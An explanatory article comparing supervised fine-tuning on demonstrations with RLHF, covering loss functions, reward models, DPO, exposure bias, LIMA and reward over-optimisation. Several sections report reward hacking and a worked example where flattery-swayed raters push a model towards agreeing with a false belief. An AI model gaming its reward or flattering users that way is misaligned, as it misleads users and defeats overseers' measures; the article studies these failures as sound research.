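# Supervised fine-tuning on expert demonstrations versus reinforcement learning from human feedback for assistant behaviour

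## How demonstrations and human comparisons train an assistant

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two methods for turning a language model that predicts text into an assistant that answers questions and carries out written requests. In SFT, the model learns to copy example answers. In RLHF, the model writes its own answers, people judge which are better, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Most assistants are trained with both. Researchers disagree about what each method contributes and which one developers should rely on more, and some favour a version of SFT in which the example answers come with explanations of why they are right.

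### The base model

Both methods start from a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its developers train it on a huge collection of documents, adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the network, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, put the collection for Meta's Llama 3 at more than 15 trillion tokens.

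A model has to learn much more than grammar to predict text well at that scale. *The persona selection model* (2026), an essay by researchers at Anthropic, gives the example of a document containing the question "What is 347 × 28?" and the first lines of a worked solution. The model needs the algorithm for long multiplication to continue it correctly. To continue a story about two former colleagues who want the same job, it needs some representation of what each of them knows and wants. The base model therefore already has much of the ability that an assistant needs.

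The base model does not reliably use that ability to help a user. In an example from the *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of the RLHF Book, an online textbook, a model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy. This is a sensible prediction, since many web pages consist of quiz questions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the problem as a mismatch between two objectives, predicting the next token of a web page and following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Their paper introduced InstructGPT, an assistant that OpenAI built from the base model GPT-3 and whose answers raters preferred to GPT-3's.

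Better prediction would not fix the mismatch. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. An assistant should know that the misconception exists without asserting it, but a model that faithfully predicted human writing would assert it in roughly half of its answers on the subject.

A developer can make a base model behave somewhat like an assistant without further training. If fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant come before the user's question, the most likely continuation is another helpful reply, and early assistants worked this way. The model is still only predicting how the text continues. Post-training, which is all the training between the base model and the finished assistant, changes the model's parameters, so the helpful behaviour no longer depends on the sample conversations.

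### Copying demonstrations

A demonstration is a prompt paired with an answer for the model to copy. Developers put each one into a fixed layout, with special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. They then train the model on the answer with the same next-token objective as in pretraining.

Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives to answer y after prompt x. A model produces an answer one token at a time, so this probability is the product of the probabilities of the single tokens, and its logarithm is a sum. The SFT loss is that sum with its sign reversed:

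−log π(y | x) = −Σⱼ log π(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

Suppose the demonstrated answer has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The whole answer then has a probability of about 0.50. The loss is the sum of the negative natural logarithms of the three probabilities, 0.11 + 0.22 + 0.36 = 0.69. Training lowers this sum by raising the probability of each demonstrated token, given the demonstrated tokens before it, so the model is never trained to continue text it generated itself.

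Developers exclude the prompt's tokens from the loss by masking them, because an assistant has to learn how to answer users and doesn't need to predict what they will ask. In a conversation with several turns, developers compute the loss on either the last reply alone or all of the assistant's replies.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations can change a model's behaviour quickly. One exercise in the RLHF Book trains OLMo 2, a base model with about a billion parameters, on No Robots, a set of human-written demonstrations. At the start, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and garbles the markers that separate the speakers. After a few hundred training steps, it gives short answers to the same prompts and stops where it should.

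Zeng and colleagues also show that, if training were perfect, SFT would produce a model that gives each answer exactly as often as the experts do. This is because minimising the loss is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the experts' answers and the model's, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If seven experts in ten would correct a user's mistake and three would decline to comment, the model would correct it 70% of the time and have no information about which response is better.

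For example, a user mistakenly says that people use only a tenth of their brains, and the model has only three possible answers. Answer A corrects the user and has a probability of 0.5, answer B agrees with the user and has a probability of 0.3, and answer C refuses to discuss the matter and has a probability of 0.2. If an expert writes A as the demonstration, the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69, and training raises the probability of A.

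B and C fall only because the three probabilities must sum to one. If the model is treated as three adjustable scores that a standard formula (the softmax) turns into probabilities, a single gradient step of size 1 moves the probabilities to 0.68, 0.18 and 0.14. The demonstration doesn't show whether agreeing is worse than refusing.

### From comparisons to a reward model

RLHF requires less work from the people who supply the data. The model, which has usually been through SFT already, writes two or more answers to a prompt, and raters compare them and pick the one they prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and 1,500 people in 75 countries. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model names Jacob Zuma. Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions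 can change, and the rater prefers this answer. Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons in bulk by having raters rank four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

People cannot read every answer that a model will write during training. Developers therefore fit a reward model, which learns from the comparisons to give any answer a score. It is typically a language model with its output layer swapped for one that returns a single number. What connects scores to comparisons is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

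P(y beats y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here r(y) is the score of answer y to the prompt. In *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Nathan Lambert derives the formula by first giving each answer a positive strength p and assuming that it beats a rival of strength p′ with probability p/(p + p′). He then writes each strength as eʳ, so that the score r can be any number, positive or negative, and divides top and bottom by the winner's strength. Answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by one point wins 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by two points wins 88%.

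The formula makes the strong assumption that disagreement between raters is noise around a single shared scale. The raters who trained InstructGPT agreed about 73% of the time, and some of their disagreement surely came from wanting different things. Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", and it has lasted largely because it worked in the early systems.

To fit the reward model, developers minimise −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all the comparisons. In the mistaken-belief example, if raters enjoy agreement, B might beat A in 73% of comparisons, and A might beat C in 73%. The loss is then smallest when B scores one point above A and A scores one point above C. Scores of A = 1, B = 2 and C = 0 fit this pattern, but so do 11, 12 and 10. As Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons determine only the differences between scores, and somebody has to choose the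 zero point. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

The scores summarise what raters chose. B scores 2 because it was popular with raters, and its being false affects that score only if they noticed and cared.

### Raising the reward

The last step of RLHF trains the assistant to score well. The objective is

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_start)

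The first term is the average score of the model's own answers. The second is the KL penalty, which grows as the model's answer probabilities move away from π_start, the probabilities it had when this stage began. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_start(y | x)) over the answers that the new model gives, and it is zero if nothing has changed. The number β sets how large the penalty is for a given divergence.

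Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. First, the reward model was trained on answers from the starting model, so its scores become unreliable for very different answers, and a model trained to maximize those scores can end up producing text that rates highly but that nobody would want (an instance of reward hacking). Second, the penalty preserves some variety. Without it, the best policy in the example is to give answer B every time.

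With the penalty in place, the optimum has an exact form:

π(y | x) = π_start(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Each answer's old probability gets multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, and Z(x), the sum of these products over all answers, rescales the results so that they add up to one. For the three answers, with β = 1:

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | Probability × eʳ | New probability |
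|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correction | 0.50 | 1 | 1.36 | 0.36 |
| B, agreement | 0.30 | 2 | 2.22 | 0.59 |
| C, refusal | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The average reward rises from 1.10 to 1.53, and subtracting the penalty of 0.21 leaves a net value of 1.33. A model that always agreed would get the full reward of 2, but a penalty of 1.20 would reduce its net value to 0.80, below the starting value of 1.10. The probability of agreement depends on β. It rises from 0.30 to only 0.36 at β = 5, but reaches 0.81 at β = 0.5.

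The demonstration raised the probability of the correction, while RLHF lowered it from 0.50 to 0.36. These results depend on the example's assumptions of a careful expert and raters swayed by flattery, so they don't show which method is better. If the expert had written B and the raters had preferred A, the effects would have been reversed.

Other differences do not depend on who supplied the data. Comparisons rank the model's own answers, including its bad ones. In this example, they show that refusing is the worst of the three, which the demonstration did not show. But the formula for the optimum only reweights answers that the starting model could already give, so an answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero. At β = 1, an answer with the top reward of 2 that the starting model would give once in a thousand times rises to about two in a thousand. Training on a demonstration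 of that answer would raise its probability directly, however unlikely it was at the start.

### Learning from the model's own answers

Developers approximate this optimum by sampling, because computing it exactly would require Z(x), a sum over every answer the model could write. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT and many other early systems, the model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm subtracts the penalty. PPO then makes the answer's tokens more likely if the result is higher than expected and less likely if it is lower. It limits the size of each update to keep training stable.

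Answers generated by the model being trained are called on-policy data, while demonstrations by a person or another model are off-policy. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, compare the SFT and reinforcement learning updates and find them closely related. Both move the parameters in the direction that makes an answer more likely, but SFT uses a demonstrated answer, while reinforcement learning uses a sampled one and multiplies the update by that answer's reward.

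SFT can be written as a special case of reinforcement learning in which the reward is 1/π(y | x) if the sampled answer exactly matches the demonstration and zero otherwise. In the example, the model would sample A half the time and receive a reward of 2 each time, so the average update would equal the SFT update. With a real answer of several hundred tokens, the model would almost never sample an exact match, so the equivalence is theoretical and not a practical guide to training.

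RLHF reinforces answers from the current model (on-policy), but the comparisons used to fit the reward model may be of answers from an earlier version. As training continues, the model's answers differ more from the ones people compared. Developers can address this by collecting new comparisons on the current best model, fitting a new reward model and training again. Ouyang and colleagues describe this loop, although most of their own comparisons were of answers from models that had only been through SFT.

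### Variants and the usual order

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant straight on the comparisons, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues found the method by turning the optimum formula around. Solved for the reward, it reads

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_start(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two answers' rewards, and the Bradley–Terry formula needs only that difference. In the table, for example, the log-ratio is log(0.59/0.30) for B and log(0.36/0.50) for A, and the first minus the second is 1, which equals the gap between their rewards. DPO therefore replaces the reward model's scores with β times these log-ratios and minimises the same loss over winners and losers by adjusting the assistant itself. "Preference optimisation" is the general name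 for any training on comparisons, whether by RLHF or by a direct method like DPO.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback works like RLHF, except that a language model, rather than human raters, judges the answers. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, an early example, a model chose the better answer in each pair based on a list of written principles.

Reinforcement learning from "verifiable rewards" replaces preference judgements with automatic checks. A program tests whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right or whether a piece of code runs correctly, and the reward is typically 1 or 0. This method suits tasks with checkable answers. Liu and colleagues regard it as a complement to RLHF, because such checks do not measure tone, tact or general helpfulness.

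The usual pipeline runs SFT before preference training because raters can make useful comparisons only if the model produces recognisable answers. If a base model replies to a question with more questions, raters have little to choose between. SFT supplies the format and a reasonable starting distribution, π_start, and preference training then shifts probability among the answers the model can already produce. Many recent pipelines add reinforcement learning from automatic checks for mathematics and code.

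The "expert" in SFT is sometimes a large, well-trained model rather than a person, as Zeng and colleagues note, and according to Lambert, demonstrations written by models now dominate SFT datasets. Developers start with a set of good prompts, often written by humans, and have a strong model produce variations on them. The same model or another one then writes the answers. This easily yields ten times as much data as they started with. A model whose answers are used as demonstrations is called a teacher model.

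SFT on a teacher model's answers can pass on preferences learned from human comparisons, even if the student has no preference training of its own. If the teacher went through RLHF, its answers reflect the preferences of the people who rated it, and the student picks up some of those preferences by copying the answers. Demonstrations from people are still necessary for tasks that existing models handle poorly, and Lambert gives professional work in healthcare and law as current examples.

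## The case for reinforcement learning from human feedback

A demonstration can only be as good as the person or teacher model that writes it, and advocates of RLHF see this as the main weakness of SFT. People can often recognise an excellent answer that they could not have written, so a model that learns from their judgements may write better answers than anyone who supplied its training data. Advocates also argue that comparisons contain information about bad answers that demonstrations lack, and that a model has to train on its own output to learn to recover from its mistakes.

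### Judging answers that one could not write

Liu and colleagues point out that many qualities people want in an assistant, such as tone, politeness and creativity, have no single correct demonstration. Someone who can't say what makes a letter of condolence tactful can still pick the more tactful of two letters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls RLHF the dominant alignment technique and similarly attributes its appeal to intuitions that are easy to get from people but hard to turn into rules.

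A simple calculation shows how a model could outperform its demonstrators. Suppose the quality of the demonstrators' answers follows a bell curve, and an SFT model matches that distribution exactly. A single answer from the model is then, on average, as good as a demonstrator's. If the model writes 16 answers and a reliable judge picks the best, that answer is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the demonstrators' mean and better than about 94% of their answers. Training the model towards these best answers raises the quality of its typical answer, and the next round of sampling starts from that higher level.

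Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tested the idea at OpenAI on Reddit posts. They fine-tuned language models on about 123,000 posts to copy the short summaries that the posters had written. They then ran RLHF on comparisons made by hired raters, whose work they checked closely. Raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves.

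Raters compared each model's summary of a post with the one the post's author had written. They preferred the summaries from an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters 61% of the time, and those from an SFT model ten times its size 43% of the time. The RLHF models had learned to write longer summaries, which accounted for about a third of the gap between the RLHF and SFT models with 6.7 billion parameters. After a correction for length, raters still preferred the larger RLHF model's summaries to the post authors' about 65% of the time.

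The demonstrators in this study were Reddit users summarising their own posts, and few of them probably took much care. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they could not afford the obvious control, an SFT model trained on an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations. Their result therefore shows that training on careful judgements beats training on casual writing, which is a weaker claim than advocates would like to make.

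InstructGPT came closer to a fair comparison, since Ouyang and colleagues used one team of about 40 contractors for both the demonstrations and the rankings. They also moved from a single task to the range of requests OpenAI's customers made, mostly open-ended writing, brainstorming and questions. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good behaviour. They even preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

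These figures combine the effects of SFT and RLHF. The figure for RLHF alone is InstructGPT's win rate of about 73% against a 175-billion-parameter model trained with SFT only. A separate group of raters, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences, so the model had not merely learned the tastes of its own raters. But InstructGPT was trained on comparisons as well as demonstrations, and Ouyang and colleagues did not put the same extra labour into more demonstrations for the SFT model.

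Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), which describes how the company built its chat models, states the advocates' view most clearly. Many on the team at first preferred demonstrations, because a model can learn from every token of one. The team stopped collecting them after 27,540. When they checked 180 human-written answers against samples from the supervised fine-tuned model, the model's answers were often just as good, so they shifted their effort to collecting human comparisons of model answers.

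"Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" argues that annotators vary in how well they write, and an SFT model learns this variation, including the worst of it. The skill of the best annotators also limits what the model can learn. The paper argues that writing skill does not limit judgement in the same way, just as people who can't paint can still appreciate and criticise art. In a human evaluation on about 4,000 prompts, the largest Llama 2 chat model beat OpenAI's ChatGPT on 36% and tied on 31.5%. That made it a competitive assistant for its time, but the comparison does not show how much of its quality came from RLHF. The paper also offers the hypothesis that RLHF is the main source of language models' superior writing.

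### What comparisons add

As the mistaken-belief example showed, a demonstration does not rank the alternatives to it, and some alternatives are far worse than others. Suppose a demonstration reads "Take two tablets", and two models both give "two" a probability of 0.7. One gives the remaining 0.3 to "2", which means the same thing, and the other gives it to "ten", which could kill someone. Both models have the same loss on this token, 0.36. One fault that Stiennon and colleagues find with copying demonstrations is that the objective does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym. Raters who see both answers will make that distinction, and the reward model learns from their choice.

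Ouyang and colleagues found a sign of the same problem in their own SFT models. After one pass through the demonstrations, the models began to get worse at predicting demonstrations they had not seen. Raters still liked the models better after further passes, so writing a good answer is evidently a different skill from predicting an expert's exact words. Ouyang and colleagues trained their models for sixteen passes.

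The difference grows as models improve. Stiennon and colleagues tested how often raters preferred the summary to which an SFT model assigned a higher probability. For pairs written by their RLHF models, this happened at most half the time, no better than chance, while their reward models predicted the raters' choice 62% of the time. The reward models were also sensitive to meaning. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time.

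A comparison still provides little information. It records one judgement about two whole answers, without showing which sentence decided it, and the better answer may itself be bad. In 35% of the safety comparisons for Llama 2, both answers were unsafe. Raters could choose the one they preferred, but neither answer was an example of what the model should have written, as a demonstration would have been.

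### Recovering from mistakes

SFT never trains a model to continue its own text, which the model has to do in use. If the model makes a strange claim in its second sentence, it has to write the third after an opening that no demonstrator would have produced, and the demonstrations offer little guidance on how to continue. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, analysed how badly a learner can do when it copies an expert over T steps, choosing one action at each step. For a language model, an action is a token, and the situation it acts in is the prompt plus everything written so far.

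Suppose the learner errs with probability ε at each step, as long as it is in a situation that the expert would also reach. In the worst case, its first error takes it into unfamiliar territory and every later step goes wrong too. A first error at step t then produces T − t + 1 mistakes. Adding up these costs, each weighted by ε, gives an upper limit on the expected number of mistakes:

Σₜ ε(T − t + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

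This sum grows with the square of T, and Ross and colleagues use the simpler, looser bound T²ε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the learner has a 90% chance of making no errors. The other 10% of runs contain enough mistakes to bring the expected number to about 5, and the looser bound allows 10. If errors did not lead to further errors, the expected number would be Tε, or 0.1.

To get near the lower figure, Ross and colleagues let the learner act and then ask the expert what it should have done in each situation it reached. They add these corrections to the training data, retrain and repeat. If the learner's error rate is ε in the situations it reaches itself, the extra cost over T steps is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately.

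With u = 1, the bound is 0.1 in the example. But when a mistake is irreversible, such as deleting a file that had no backup, u can be as large as T, and the bound is T²ε again. A false statement is easier to recover from, because the assistant can withdraw it in its next sentence.

RLHF is also on-policy, but the model usually gets a single score for the whole answer rather than corrections from an expert. Advocates can fairly say that RLHF addresses exposure bias, but the linear bound does not automatically apply to it.

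Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give a strong reply on behalf of copying. The older analysis takes a fixed error rate per step and asks what it could cost. They instead analyse the log loss that SFT actually uses, and bound the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in the sequence. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

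J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ)/n

where J is the average total reward, R is the largest total reward possible, |Π| is the number of different policies the learner could represent, and n is the number of demonstrations. The length T does not appear.

In the example, the learner had roughly a 10% chance of departing from the expert over 100 steps. If the demonstrations were twice as long, the per-step error rate ε would stay at 0.001 under the older analysis, and the expected number of mistakes would nearly quadruple, from 4.9 to 18.8. Under the new bound, the limit on the learner's overall chance of departing stays the same, because a longer demonstration also contains more tokens to learn from. At that limit, ε halves and the expected number of mistakes only doubles, to 9.7.

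The proof needs several conditions:

- The learner must be able to represent the expert's behaviour exactly.
- It must use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. Otherwise, the range of possible policies grows with the length of the task.
- The total reward must stay within a fixed range. If every step can earn a point, the loss grows in proportion to length, though still not with its square.
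- The expert must be deterministic. If the expert's choices vary and every step earns reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length, unless no single action changes the expected outcome by much.

Assistants meet some of these conditions better than others. Their parameters are shared, and giving each whole answer a single score keeps the reward in a fixed range. Human demonstrators vary, but with the reward in that range, this variation slows learning without bringing back the penalty for length.

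The doubtful condition is that the model can represent the expert's policy exactly. A doctor who writes demonstrations draws on experience that the model lacks, so the model may be unable to reproduce the doctor's choices. Foster and colleagues show that if the best available policy still errs at some rate per step, the resulting loss in performance can again be multiplied by the length of the task.

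Foster and colleagues' experiments fit this reading. They gave each learner the same architecture as its expert, so it could in principle represent the expert's behaviour. As they lengthened a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the learners' losses stayed flat or shrank. In a simple language task, closing a string of brackets in the right order, losses grew with length. They attribute this to the more complex network that longer strings require.

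Foster and colleagues also construct problems that favour RLHF, in which the expert's behaviour is very complicated but a good outcome is easy to reach. Copying the expert takes many demonstrations, while a learner that tries its own actions and finds out how good each one was needs only a few attempts. Labelling recorded demonstrations with how good each action was does not help, because the learner has to try the actions itself. They admit that these problems are somewhat contrived, but the situation is familiar. An expert's essay contains hundreds of arbitrary choices of wording, and an assistant can write a good essay without reproducing any of them.

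### Practice or human judgement

Human comparisons may deserve less of the credit for the benefits of RLHF if those benefits come from training the model on its own output. Inverse reinforcement learning, an older method, also trains the model this way, but it infers the reward from expert demonstrations alone. The reward is high for behaviour that resembles the expert's, and the model learns to increase it. This also reduces exposure bias, without requiring human comparisons.

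RLHF would then have one distinctive advantage, which is that the model could surpass the demonstrators. This requires the learned reward to be accurate and the demonstrations to leave room for improvement. The reward may not be accurate enough, since models are known to exploit flaws in reward models, and demonstrations made with great care may leave little to improve.

The summarisation study gives a way to test this. A learner that only recovers from its mistakes and otherwise copies its demonstrators should at best match them, winning about 50% of comparisons against their summaries. Such practice could explain a rise from the SFT model's 43% to 50%, but it can't easily explain 61%, or the larger model's 65% after the correction for length. Those results required judgements about which summaries were better than the Reddit authors' own, which left plenty of room for improvement.

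The Llama 2 team's check of 180 answers supports the same conclusion. If the SFT model's answers already rivalled those of its human writers, exposure bias was doing them little visible harm, and RLHF had little of it to correct. But the check also supports the sceptic's point about good demonstrations, because more skilled writers are harder to surpass.

To improve through practice, a model also needs some way to tell good output from bad. If it trains on unselected samples of its own answers, the average update is zero, because it already gives those answers exactly as often as they appear. Up to their fourth RLHF version, the Llama 2 team had the model write several answers to each prompt, used the reward model to pick the best, and fine-tuned on that answer much as they would on a demonstration. Because the loss was the ordinary SFT loss, the improvement had to come from the choice of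 answers.

Stiennon and colleagues generated many summaries of each post and kept the one that scored highest, using either ROUGE or a reward model trained on human comparisons. ROUGE, a standard automatic measure, scores a summary by its overlap with a human-written one, so it is a crude reward based on demonstrations. As the number of candidates increased, quality peaked sooner under ROUGE than under the reward model, and at a much lower level. A better reward inferred from demonstrations might narrow the gap, but in this study the human comparisons clearly helped.

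### Optimising the reward too far

The need for an accurate reward is a more serious problem for advocates of the method. The KL penalty is meant to limit reward hacking, which is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Researchers call the result over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while the quality it should represent stalls or falls.

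Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models against one reward model with progressively weaker KL penalties, and had raters judge the summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, ratings fell increasingly below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the two were negatively correlated, so summaries the reward model scored higher tended to be worse.

Measuring reward model overoptimisation in detail would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human raters with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

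The gold score first rose and then fell, and simple formulas described its path. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. If the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the best, the gold score is

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it is

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to each set-up. As an illustration, take α = 1 and β = 0.2 in the first formula. The gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. By d = 5, it is back to zero, and all the optimisation has been wasted.

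Random noise in the proxy would not by itself produce this decline. If a score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, then quality keeps rising with the score, on average by half as much. Gao and colleagues conclude that a fall requires more unusual noise or a different kind of failure, such as a relationship between score and quality that holds for ordinary answers but breaks down for extreme ones.

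Reward models may be biased towards longer answers. When raters had improved a summary by making it shorter, Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model preferred the improved version only 63% of the time, compared with 76% for human judges. A model trained hard to maximise a reward with this bias will pad its answers.

Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The KL penalty kept the model closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without the penalty, so stopping training early would have had the same effect. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

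Direct methods such as DPO also over-optimise, although they train no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for length did not eliminate the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

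How far a developer can safely optimise depends on how many comparisons there are. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a rule for this. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation has no information left to use and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. The rule closely fitted the experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and up to 300,000 comparisons. It also implies steeply diminishing returns, since going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M but raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

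These results apply to a fixed set of comparisons. The Llama 2 team collected new ones in weekly batches, using answers from their latest models. They also checked their models against a second reward model, trained on more varied public data, and saw no sign that rising scores had diverged from human preferences. New comparisons keep the reward model accurate for the assistant's current answers, but they do not correct errors that the raters share, since each new batch will contain the same errors.

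## The case for training on demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning uses no reward model, so the assistant has no flawed score to exploit. Supporters of demonstrations see this as a safety advantage. They also argue that a base model needs only a small number of good examples to become a useful assistant, and that newer methods can reduce exposure bias without collecting comparisons.

### How few demonstrations are enough

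In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 demonstrations, with no preference training. They took 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and adapted the other 50 from an existing dataset. The prompts covered many subjects, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant.

Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of the leading assistants of April 2023. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. These systems are now obsolete, but their developers had far more data, possibly including millions of real users' prompts.

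Zhou and colleagues explain the result with their superficial alignment hypothesis. They propose that a model's knowledge and abilities come almost entirely from pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people.

Their best evidence for this comes from conversations. The 1,000 demonstrations each had a single question and answer, and in ten live conversations LIMA failed on 15 of its 42 replies. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 sample dialogues and retrained the model, it failed on 1 of 46 replies, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty dialogues are far too few to teach a model to converse from scratch, so it must already have had most of the ability.

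When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers, its ratings stayed flat. Filtering the answers for quality raised its average rating by half a point on a six-point scale.

LIMA and DaVinci003 had different base models, so LIMA's win doesn't show that demonstrations are better than RLHF. A fair test would have applied RLHF to the same LLaMA model. LIMA was also less reliable than a commercial product, as Zhou and colleagues admit. Only 13 of its demonstrations dealt with harmful requests, and it responded safely to just 6 of 10 prompts with malicious intent.

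Crowd workers may also have mistaken good style for good content. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the fine-tuned models did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse.

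In one example, the imitation model had to explain how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another. It copied the structure of ChatGPT's answer, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its content was completely wrong. Training on more of ChatGPT's answers did not close the gap in ability between the two models, but starting from a larger base model narrowed it.

This result supports the superficial alignment hypothesis but also weakens the evidence for it. If fine-tuning mostly changes style, a small model trained to copy ChatGPT should adopt ChatGPT's style but keep its own limited knowledge, which is what happened. But if raters overlook factual errors in confident answers, LIMA's ratings are weaker evidence of its quality than they seemed. RLHF has the same problem, since its comparisons come from similar raters.

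Gudibande and colleagues also found that imitation works well on a narrow task. They had ChatGPT write about 6,000 questions and answers in the style of one factual benchmark, and a model trained on these quickly approached ChatGPT's accuracy on it. Demonstrations can therefore improve more than style if they cover the task.

Later tests of the hypothesis support the same conclusion. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on either LIMA's 1,000 examples or 1,000 examples of a particular task. The task-specific examples gave much better results on both mathematics and multi-step reasoning questions.

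*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports an attempt to isolate the superficial part of post-training by changing only the model's last layer, which turns its internal state into token probabilities. This change made a base model's answers safe and free of toxic language, but left a clear gap on mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

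"Superficial" has no agreed meaning in this debate. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a measurable version. They ask how long a computer program has to be to reach a given score on a task when it can call on the base model:

C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P on task T, using model θ, ≥ δ }

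Here P is the program, θ is the model's parameters and δ is the target score. The program might contain a prompt, some compressed training examples or a set of changes to the parameters. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would need a very long program without a pretrained model need only a short one with it.

The programs were short. Without adaptation, the three base models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that.

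Full post-training still improved scores. Vergara-Browne and colleagues got a best score of 58.4% from the base version of a smaller model, SmolLM3, and 82.8% from the post-trained version. Some of that gain may have come from the benchmark's own training problems, which were included in the post-training data.

Finding a short program may still take many examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured only the finished program, and training on a large dataset can produce a small set of parameter changes. The information in the program could also come from comparisons, so the hypothesis doesn't specifically favour demonstrations. But it does suggest that turning a strong base model into an assistant is a small job. A modest set of careful demonstrations can do much of that job, though it can't be expected to add skills the demonstrations don't cover.

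### Why imitation may be safer

Paul Christiano, who led some of the early research on RLHF, sees a "simple reason" to think imitation is safer. A model that imitates will not deliberately do something its demonstrator wouldn't, whereas a model that learns from reward may find very creative ways to get that reward, some of which may be harmful.

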